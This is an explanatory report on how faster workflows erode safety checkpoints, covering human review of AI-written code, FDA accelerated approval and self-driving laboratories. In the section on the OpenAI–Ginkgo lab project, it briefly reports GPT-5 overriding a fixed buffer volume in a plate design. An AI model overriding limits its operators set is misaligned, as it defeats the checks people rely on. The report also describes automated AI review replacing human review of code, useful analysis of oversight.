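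All three firms had checks for what they regarded as software releases, but the damage came from changes they didn't regard as releases. A safer rule would sort changes, whether or not they are code, by how many machines they reach at once and how quickly someone can undo them.

### AI-written code and human review

The new sequence relies on colleagues reading each other's changes, and AI tools now produce changes faster than colleagues can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and the company attributed about 90% of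 pull requests to AI.

Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment, which the study counts as substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

For every 100 pull requests before the surge, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 11 to 99. The number with substantive review also rose, from about 39 to 65, but this was a smaller share of the total.

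The company had long review queues and then began bypassing review, as the squeeze argument predicts. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of substantively reviewed changes took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold was 114 hours at the peak and still about 73 in 2026. Turnaround for all changes improved again because fewer went through substantive review. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

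The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages, and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and had many new code repositories, so the results may not apply to older systems.

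AI-written changes were also larger, with a median of 66 lines against 41 for other changes. This weakens a safeguard, because fast deployment was safe partly because changes were small. Automated review can make up for some of the lost attention, but an AI reviewer may well miss the same things as the AI that wrote the code.

Human review of public code shows a similar but less clear decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests a few very active people account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many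 AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

AI also helps human reviewers. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and far fewer let it post comments on its own. Interviews suggested that developers often turned to AI review because review volume had already grown, but the results did not support the idea that AI review removes that problem.

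DORA's findings on stability are less reassuring than the single company's figures. In Google's (2025) survey, 95% of respondents relied on AI and 30% had little or no trust in the code it wrote. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarizes the result as higher throughput, often with lower stability. Both studies can be right because DORA asks people at many organizations about failures in use, while He and colleagues counted reversals and follow-up fixes at one company.

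Amazon is the best-known firm reported to have restored human sign-off in 2026, though it disputes much of the reporting. Its retail site had several serious outages in early March. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI were false. It also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that an early version of an internal document named AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting.

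There is more support for a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems. NDTV, citing internal documents that Business Insider obtained, reports that engineers had to document each change, have two people review it, and pass automated reliability checks. The rule applied whether a person or AI wrote the change, so it may be compatible with Amazon's denial. Amazon had already confirmed a smaller step, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, as one of its new safeguards after an interruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025. It blamed the interruption on misconfigured access controls rather than AI.

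The same documents attribute 6.3 million lost orders on March 5 to a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. If that is accurate, the costliest of these outages came from a bypassed gate, and faster or better code review would not have prevented it. DORA would normally warn against adding approvals after an outage, but it also warns against treating all changes alike. Amazon's reset was temporary and limited to the systems where a fault would do the most damage, so it should create fewer large batches than a company-wide rule.

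## Accelerated drug approval

A software firm can reverse most bad releases within minutes, but nobody can remove a drug from patients who have already taken it. Drug regulators therefore carry out their main checks before a drug is used. Since 1992, the US has approved some drugs on early evidence and postponed the decisive trial until they are on sale.

### The ordinary sequence

A company first tests a new compound in cells and animals. Before giving it to people, the company must file an application with the FDA. According to the AI Now Institute, the application contains the study design, the animal data, the lead investigator's qualifications and an ethics board's approval. In phase I, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. Phase II tests it on up to a few hundred patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment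 in hundreds or thousands of patients. The pivotal trials, on which the case for approval rests, are usually phase III trials.

The company then sends the FDA its results and a description of its manufacturing, and a standard review takes about ten months. After approval, the company must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and the FDA can require further studies. Each phase lasts months or years and exposes more people than the one before, much like a staged rollout.

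### Approval on a surrogate endpoint

Phase III trials are slow because the outcomes that matter to patients take a long time to appear. A trial that measures survival has to run until enough people have died for a difference to show. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of such an outcome. Cancer researchers mainly use response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, and progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. A scan can show a response within a few months.

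The FDA created the accelerated pathway in 1992, after years of pressure from AIDS patients who were dying while trials ran. For a serious disease without good treatments, the FDA can approve a drug based on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or better. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

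In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) estimate the time saved at about three years. The early evidence is limited. Among 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval, 70 rested on a trial with no comparison group, and the median trial had 143 patients. By the rule of three, a side effect seen in none of 143 patients could still affect 1 patient in 50.

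A drug can improve a surrogate without helping the patient, or do harm that the surrogate doesn't capture. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, tested two of these drugs in patients whose irregular beats they had been shown to suppress. Although the drugs improved this surrogate, 63 of the 755 patients on them died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, which is more than double the death rate.

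Patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer, but they may have been healthier to begin with. The evidence for a surrogate should therefore also show, across many trials, that drugs with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on survival. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) describes that association as weak to moderate for the usual cancer surrogates.

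### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial with 463 women. About 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. Early birth was a surrogate for the outcome that mattered, illness and death among newborns.

The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women, and its results, reported in 2019, showed almost no difference in early births (11.0% before 35 weeks on the drug, 11.5% on placebo). The newborns did no better either. The early approval had helped slow the trial, because few American women would risk getting a placebo when their doctors could prescribe the drug. Most participants therefore came from Russia and Ukraine, which allowed the manufacturer to argue that they were at lower risk than the Americans in the first trial.

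The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in October 2020. The company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. The FDA withdrew the approval in April 2023, 12 years after granting it and four years after the larger trial found no benefit. Doctors could still prescribe Makena during those four years.

### What became of the cancer approvals

Cancer drugs made up more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020, so they offer the best data. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, examined all 129 cancer drug approvals of this kind from 2013 to 2023, counting each approved use of a drug separately. At least five years had passed since 46 of these approvals. The FDA had converted 29 of them to regular approval, 10 were off the market, and 7 were still undecided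 after a median of 6.3 years.

Only 20 of the 46 had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial. Even if all 20 were among the 29 conversions, at least 9 drug uses got regular approval without either. For the 48 conversions in the whole group, the evidence was as follows:

| Main evidence for conversion | Number of approvals |
|---|---|
| Longer survival | 19 |
| Longer time before the tumour grew or the patient died | 21 |
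| Tumour shrinkage, with or without its duration | 7 |
| None, since the confirmatory trial was negative | 1 |

In 28 of 48 cases, then, the FDA relied on a surrogate endpoint both to grant accelerated approval and to convert it to regular approval. In the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Cliff said that the FDA gives up "significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it becomes harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

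A drug that hasn't been shown to extend survival may still do so. Patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease worsens, and later treatments can obscure the difference in survival, especially in slow-growing cancers. Cliff recommends collecting good quality-of-life data for those cancers. But confirmatory trials were meant to settle the question, and for more than half of these approvals they hadn't done so after five years.

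Liu and colleagues report that, for approvals between 2013 and 2017, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 and the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6. Part of the fall in time to withdrawal may be an artefact, because nobody studying this in 2024 could have seen a 2017 approval last 9.9 years.

Tibau and colleagues covered a longer period, from 1992 to 2022. Of 166 accelerated approvals, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval after a median of 3.1 years, 30 had been withdrawn after a median of 3.8 years, and 34 were still open. Conversion took a median of 2.2 years for drugs that turned out to extend life and 3.7 years for the others. They conclude that doctors should treat a late confirmatory trial as a warning sign.

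Many people take these drugs before anyone knows whether they benefit patients. Naci and colleagues estimated that about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs during the early-access period for approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. About 30,000 of them, or 17%, took a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew.

### The 2022 reform

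In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval or start within a set time after it. Congress also simplified the procedure for withdrawing a drug. The Makena case shows why an early start helps, since patients are more willing to join a trial when they can't get the drug any other way.

Conversion to full approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between companies, because a firm that believes in its drug has more reason to start the trial early. Of the 102 converted approvals, 81 already had a trial running, so for drugs like these the reform would change the timetable of about one in five.

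The FDA has used both new powers. In February 2024 it completed its first withdrawal under the simplified procedure, for the blood cancer drug Pepaxto, three years after approving it. A confirmatory trial had suggested that patients on Pepaxto died sooner. The next month the FDA declined to approve Regeneron's lymphoma drug odronextamab. Regeneron said the only obstacle was that its confirmatory trials had not enrolled enough patients. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency could now withdraw accelerated approvals "more quickly" (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2024).

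It is still unknown whether companies confirm benefits sooner under the new law. The median time from accelerated to regular approval is about three years, and the first drugs approved under the law are only now reaching that point.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Another law of 1992 changed the length of the review. Drug companies agreed to pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, found that approvals had begun to cluster in the weeks before the deadline. It compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

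Drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Both estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. For withdrawals, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

Three FDA staff members, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, replied in the same journal that the dataset contained errors and that they found no significant difference after correcting them. Carpenter and his co-authors accepted some corrections but maintained that the association held. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues reported the association again in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, using a wider set of safety measures. With so few withdrawals, reclassifying a few drugs can change the result substantially, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

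The cause of the safety gap is also uncertain. Hurried reviewers may skip a last round of questions. But difficult applications take longest, so doubtful drugs might collect near the deadline even if nobody hurried. Difficulty could explain part of the safety gap, but it can't easily explain why approvals bunched just before a date that Congress and the agency had chosen. The study is reasonable evidence that a deadline can weaken a review even when the formal standard stays the same.

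### Overlapping phases in the COVID-19 vaccine trials

COVID-19 vaccine developers saved most of their time by overlapping steps. Pfizer and BioNTech combined phases II and III in one trial of about 44,000 people, and manufacturers made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies and governments risked paying for doses they would have to throw away, but the trials were still full-size.

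The FDA kept a minimum waiting period too. In October 2020 it told developers that it expected a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, because most vaccine side effects appear within about six weeks. It authorized the Pfizer vaccine on December 11. By then the trial had recorded 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95%. The trial measured the illness itself rather than a surrogate, which was possible so quickly only because the virus was spreading fast.

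Even a trial of that size can miss the rarest side effects. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in about 4 of every million people who received it. With about 22,000 people in the vaccine group, the trial had only about an 8% chance of including even one case. One did occur, in a 25-year-old man. The company paused the trial but resumed it because investigators saw no clear link to the vaccine. US health agencies recommended pausing use of the vaccine in April 2021, after doctors reported six cases among nearly 7 million doses.

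Heart inflammation was more common after the Pfizer vaccine, but mostly in a group that the main trial barely covered. Oster and colleagues (2022) found about 106 reported cases per million second doses among boys aged 16 and 17, or roughly 1 in 9,400. The trial included only a few hundred participants of that age.

Two months of follow-up also couldn't show how long protection would last. After authorization, the companies offered the vaccine to people in the placebo groups. This was fair to them but ended the long-term comparison, so early access made later evidence harder to collect, as it had with Makena.

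### The cost of delay

If a new drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, a review that takes a year longer means 10,000 more people die. These deaths are less visible than the ones a bad drug causes. A patient injured by a drug can sue, testify or appear on the news, while the family of someone who died waiting may never know that a treatment existed. A regulator who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be too slow.

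The best evidence of what early access achieves comes from Naci and colleagues, who used trial results to estimate how much longer Medicare patients lived because they got cancer drugs at accelerated approval rather than after the confirmatory trial. They estimated a total gain of about 76,000 years of life, an average of five months for each patient treated. The estimate covers only survival among Medicare patients, so it excludes symptom relief, side effects and patients without Medicare.

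Three approvals, for two immune therapies and a chemotherapy drug, accounted for 68% of the years of life gained, and the other 87 accounted for the remaining 24,000. More than half of the patients took drugs for uses that had not been shown to extend life. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year gained ranged from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

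Strong drugs often stand out early, so supporters of speed would be only partly right to reply that the many disappointments were unavoidable because nobody knew in advance which three approvals would matter. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, give the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 on blood counts. Its effect was so large that it shows up in national death statistics. Tibau and colleagues likewise found that drugs with better early results converted sooner. A regulator that reserved the fast path for drugs with large early effects would probably keep much of the benefit with fewer failures, although it would miss drugs whose value emerges slowly.

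A similar argument applies to the review deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster reviews under the 1992 fee law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety lost 56,000 on a deliberately extreme estimate. The law could therefore be a large net benefit even if Carpenter's finding is correct. However, the law paid for more reviewers as well as imposing deadlines, and extra staff can speed up a review without shortening the time anyone spends on it.

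### The regulator's changes of 2025 and 2026

Marty Makary, who led the FDA until May 2026, made speed his main theme. In February 2026 he and Vinay Prasad, then a senior FDA official, announced that the agency would by default require one pivotal trial instead of two, plus supporting evidence such as laboratory work on how the drug acts. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that this changed policy, not the law, which has allowed single-trial approval since 1997. AJMC adds that the change matters most for common diseases, because drugs for cancer and rare diseases often needed only one trial already.

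Prasad and Makary acknowledge that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial, but only about a 0.06% chance of doing so in two. They argue that this matters less than it used to, because companies now understand the biology and rarely test inert substances. Their argument depends on how many drugs in pivotal trials work. The table assumes 1,000 candidate drugs and trials that detect a working drug 90% of the time, and excludes the supporting evidence.

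| Candidates that work | Trials required | Working drugs approved | Useless drugs approved | Useless share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 100 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

If half the candidates work, a second trial blocks about 12 useless drugs and 45 good ones, so Prasad and Makary have a strong case for requiring only one. If only a tenth work, as may be true for poorly understood diseases, a fifth of the drugs approved after one trial would be useless. Prasad and Makary partly allow for this by reserving the right to demand a second trial when a drug's mechanism is unclear or the first trial measures a surrogate outcome.

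Their calculation concerns whether drugs work, but a second trial also adds patients in whom a rare side effect might appear. Dropping that trial weakens this check for common-disease drugs, which may reach millions of people. Prasad and Makary say the FDA is starting to collect better data on all products after approval, so part of the safety check would happen once patients are already taking the drug.

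Epstein and Niazi propose a more selective rule in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*. They expect regulators to receive many more drug candidates because of AI, and they want the FDA to state which uncertainty each piece of required evidence is meant to resolve. Laboratory comparison may resolve the uncertainty about a near copy of an existing biological drug, where another trial in patients adds little, but only a trial can resolve it for an Alzheimer's drug with an untried mechanism.

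In April 2026 the FDA announced that AstraZeneca and Amgen had begun trials in which its scientists could follow safety signals and results in real time. An FDA official said this could save "months, if not years", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026). The agency sees summary signals, not every patient's data. At first it will follow only measures agreed with the company in advance, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*.

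This could improve safety as well as speed, because a regulator might spot harm while the trial is still running. It also removes the weeks when finished data sit waiting, which add little to patients' safety. The danger is that repeated looks at the data make a false positive more likely. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work at a single look, and researchers may declare success at any of five evenly spaced looks, the chance rises to about 14%. Statisticians can correct for this if everyone sets the rules beforehand.

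The agency is also trying to speed up the start of clinical testing. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) proposes a pilot in which companies would submit their first-in-human applications in parts, with help from research institutions. It also clarifies which manufacturing data a phase I trial needs, since some companies had been sending more than necessary. The FDA expects this to save 6 to 12 months. Leaving out the extra data does not make patients less safe if the data really were unnecessary.

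The largest cut to the review itself came in a priority voucher pilot announced in June 2025. Companies whose drugs matched national priorities could get a decision in one to two months instead of 10 to 12 (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The legal standards for approval didn't change. Companies could submit documents in advance, so reviewers' working time shrank by less than the decision time did. A council of experts discussed each review team's recommendation with senior agency leaders before the responsible FDA centre decided.

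The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, some of them eight months or more ahead of the normal schedule. One was a cholesterol pill from Merck (Fidler, 2026, *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill*). Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Others suspected that companies got vouchers for meeting President Trump's demands on drug prices. The complaints were about haste and favouritism rather than a known injury, but the approvals are too recent to show whether the short reviews missed side effects that are rare or slow to appear.

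The clearest recent safety reversal involved Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that took the older accelerated pathway. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in 2023 because it made patients produce a shortened muscle protein. A confirmatory trial missed its main goal, but in 2024 a senior FDA official overruled reviewers and widened the approval. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. The FDA asked the maker to stop shipments that July and later restricted Elevidys to patients who can walk. Patients receive the drug as a single infusion, so those already treated could not stop taking it.

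Much of Makary's programme has since stalled. Citing Reuters, McGovern reports that the FDA has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left and has shelved the pilot, and that career scientists again control the timelines of the remaining drugs, though the health department says the pilot is continuing. In July, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas disowned some of the policies Makary had issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. The status of the single-trial default is uncertain because Makary and Prasad had also announced it in a journal article.

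Diamantas made the statement in a private letter to a member of Congress, which BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (2026) found ironic. According to an earlier statement filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), announcing policy through articles, press releases and podcasts left researchers unsure what was official. Companies can't plan trials around approval criteria they don't know. The same filing criticizes the FDA for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease after earlier indicating otherwise, so the confusion did not always speed up approval.

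Diamantas's own resignation took effect on December 4 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*), and Sara Brenner has replaced him. Analysts cited in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) doubt that the agency will have a permanent head before Trump's term ends. The FDA also has more than 1,000 open jobs after many staff left in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Losing reviewers leaves less time for each review, as a rise in applications does. The agency also seems to have stopped publishing its rejection letters, which had let outsiders see why it turned a drug down (Angus Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

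## Self-driving laboratories

Research laboratories have some written safety rules, but many of their checks happen only because a person is doing the work. A chemist who weighs out a powder by hand can also notice that the jar has cracked or that the powder has turned a strange colour. When robots do the weighing in a self-driving laboratory, this check disappears without anyone deciding to remove it.

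### One turn of the loop

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the work of such a laboratory as a repeating cycle. The software uses current knowledge to select an experiment, translates it into machine instructions, runs it and analyses the data. When people did this work, each step included a pause when somebody could object.

| Step | The pause when people did the work | What usually takes its place |
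|---|---|---|
| Propose | A supervisor or safety officer reviews the hazards of a new procedure | Limits that people set once, before the first run |
| Plan | Someone has to order the materials, and a supplier or storekeeper can refuse | A fixed stock that the software may draw on |
| Run | A technician watches the experiment | Sensors and automatic cut-offs |
| Measure and interpret | An expert reads the data and may doubt them | A program that classifies the result |
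| Propose again | Colleagues and peer reviewers criticize a result before others build on it | Usually nothing, since the next experiment starts at once |

Setting limits once replaces hundreds of hazard reviews with one. This is sensible when the experiments are close variants, because the tenth version of a safe mixture rarely needs another review. It is riskier when the software can choose experiments very different from those the reviewers considered.

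Peer review came before many outsiders built on a result, though it never delayed a team's own next experiment. Within a team, a week of manual work left time for a colleague to object, whereas a closed loop can build on a result within hours.

Many newer laboratories use language models to operate the software and write protocols. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that these models need to be more reliable than models that only produce text, because a wrong command can break equipment, waste scarce materials or put someone in danger.

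### A-Lab and the reading of results

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders by mixing and heating other powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and Fei, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), lowers the count to 36 out of 57.

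People made the hazard and purchasing decisions before the campaign began. They had a program search a database of predicted materials and exclude those containing radioactive or very rare elements, as well as mercury and arsenic because they are toxic. From the 146 candidates that would be stable in air, they picked targets whose ingredients were easy to get. They did not exclude lead, and several targets contained it. A laboratory can handle lead safely, but they decided such questions for all 353 experiments with one list of exclusions.

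The robots heated each mixture for four hours, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how their atoms are arranged. A neural network compared each pattern with simulated patterns of known and predicted compounds. A second program then used Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern came close to the measured one. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the synthesis counted as a success. Otherwise the software tried other recipes until none were left.

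No expert had to agree with a reading before the laboratory acted on it. The readings also went into a growing database of 88 reactions, which the software used to skip recipes whose outcome it could infer. This could cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%, but a misread pattern could also lead the software to skip the experiment that would have exposed the mistake.

Chemists at Princeton and University College London then examined the published patterns and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). They looked closely at 36 claimed successes and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them. The 36 included two products made with human help and left out seven in which the target was less than half of the sample.

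| Error | Claimed successes affected |
|---|---|
| The model fits the X-ray data too badly to prove anything | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common error came from the database of predictions, which gives each kind of atom its own place in the crystal. In real crystals, two metals often share the same places at random, and chemists had already described many of these disordered versions. Five of A-Lab's compounds containing lead were probably relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must first test whether known materials explain the data equally well. They also concluded that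 automated Rietveld analysis was not yet reliable.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, had replied to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he offered more data in support of the compounds and readily acknowledged that a human could analyse the samples better. He wrote that he aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do without that help.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, in January 2026. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis.

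The dispute isn't fully settled, because the A-Lab team counts a disordered version of a target as a success, while its critics count it as a known material. One in ten reported successes lacked adequate support by the team's own figures, and nearly all did by the critics' standard. But both sides agree that an expert reads these patterns better than A-Lab's software did, and in both cases the expert reading changed the published result.

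Keeping the missing checkpoint would probably have taken little effort. A-Lab reported two or three successes a day, few enough for a crystallographer to check each one while the furnaces kept running. Instead, 17 days of experiments led to a correction 26 months later, although the objections were public within weeks. The known harm was to the scientific record, and nobody was hurt.

### Automatic checks before a run

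A 2026 project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks kept more of the safety checkpoints. It used a cloud laboratory, which OpenAI describes as an automated laboratory that people run remotely through software. OpenAI argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and such laboratories are one answer to the growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes an effort to make a protein more cheaply in cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the mixtures, Ginkgo's robots made them, and the measurements went back to the model. Over six rounds in six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. Other tests brought the totals to more than 580 plates and about 36,000 mixtures. The cost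 of the test protein fell from the previous best of $698 per gram to $422.

Every design had to pass an automated check before it reached the robots. The program checked the plate layout, the standards and controls, the number of repeats, the permitted volumes and whether each ingredient was in stock. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed, because some would fail.

Two flawed plates got through, and the team noticed only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed buffer volume to make room for other ingredients, so the total volume of each mixture was too large. The team then added a check to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose.

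Two known failures in 480 is a good record, but a plate that produces no protein is easy to notice. A subtler design fault could have made a good mixture look like a poor one, and the count wouldn't include it.

These checks mostly establish that an experiment is well formed and that the machines can run it. People provided much of the remaining oversight by writing the robots' protocols, preparing and loading the materials, and deciding what to buy. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional ingredients, and the team bought those that were commercially available, so purchasing remained a checkpoint. The fixed stock also limited how dangerous a mixture could be. These safeguards were adequate for making tiny volumes of a harmless fluorescent protein, but a laboratory that stocks more dangerous materials would need a separate hazard check.

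In the first three rounds, the project also used another language model as a reviewer, which scored the designs in the role of a senior scientist. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with low scores, and results kept improving in two later rounds without any scoring. Smith and colleagues could not establish that designs with higher scores were better. The reviewer was judging promise rather than safety, but its record is a reason to test an AI reviewer before relying on it as a checkpoint.

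### Hazards at the bench

There is little hard evidence of injuries from self-driving laboratories. Most of the case for new safeguards rests on accidents in ordinary laboratories and on what robots fail to notice. *PREVENT* (2025), a paper on mobile robot chemists, lists spills, broken glassware and contaminated gloves, which can lead to toxic exposure, fire or explosion if nobody deals with them. The robots' lithium-ion batteries are an added hazard because they can explode in a fire.

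A technician would normally spot a puddle on the floor, but the distance sensors that keep a robot from hitting a wall can miss one, or miss a small vial. A robot may also drop a vial and continue working. According to *PREVENT*, robots have relatively few ways to determine whether it is safe to proceed.

Automation also reduces staff's exposure to hazardous substances through enclosed machines, automatic locks and controlled atmospheres, as *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) notes. But people still set up the machines and step in when something goes wrong, which may be when the hazard is greatest. Across A-Lab's stations, hardware errors averaged about 3.9% over a year and a half, and staff could fix them by hand while the rest of the laboratory kept running.

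*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes simulating each experiment in a digital copy of the laboratory. Software checks the experiment against safety limits, building on the *Safe-SDL* (2026) framework for these laboratories. The limits cover how much a container holds, how close machines may come to each other, how fast they may shake a sample and which chemicals are compatible. The software rejects any experiment that would cause a collision or a hazardous reaction. Scientists can replay the run afterwards and inspect odd steps.

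The aim is to close a "syntax-to-safety gap", in which a command is correctly written but dangerous to carry out. The glucose-and-ribose plate was a harmless example of a similar problem. A simulation can apply known limits consistently to every run, but it can't reject a dangerous reaction that is missing from its table. Such omissions are most likely in new chemistry, where these laboratories are also meant to be most useful.

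Language models could fill some of the gaps if they judged hazards well. LabSafety Bench (Zhou et al.) tested 19 models on laboratory safety. The best did well on multiple-choice questions, but none scored above 70% at identifying the hazards in realistic scenarios. Those models are now at least a generation old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

Newer tests resemble lab work more closely. LABSHIELD tests whether models can recognize hazards and plan safely from several camera views. *Labference* (2026) tests whether a model chooses a suitable next action after seeing what happened, since a model could pass a written test and still carry on after a vial is dropped. Developers of working systems keep a person involved. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's AutoLabs turns a scientist's goals into robot instructions and checks its own work, but Rock-Torcivia (2026)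 reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that it still needs an expert in the loop.

### DNA orders and remote laboratories

A biological design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes the DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from a supplier. The supplier can compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse the order. This screening happens outside the laboratory, so a closed loop doesn't remove it, though a faster loop may give suppliers more orders to screen.

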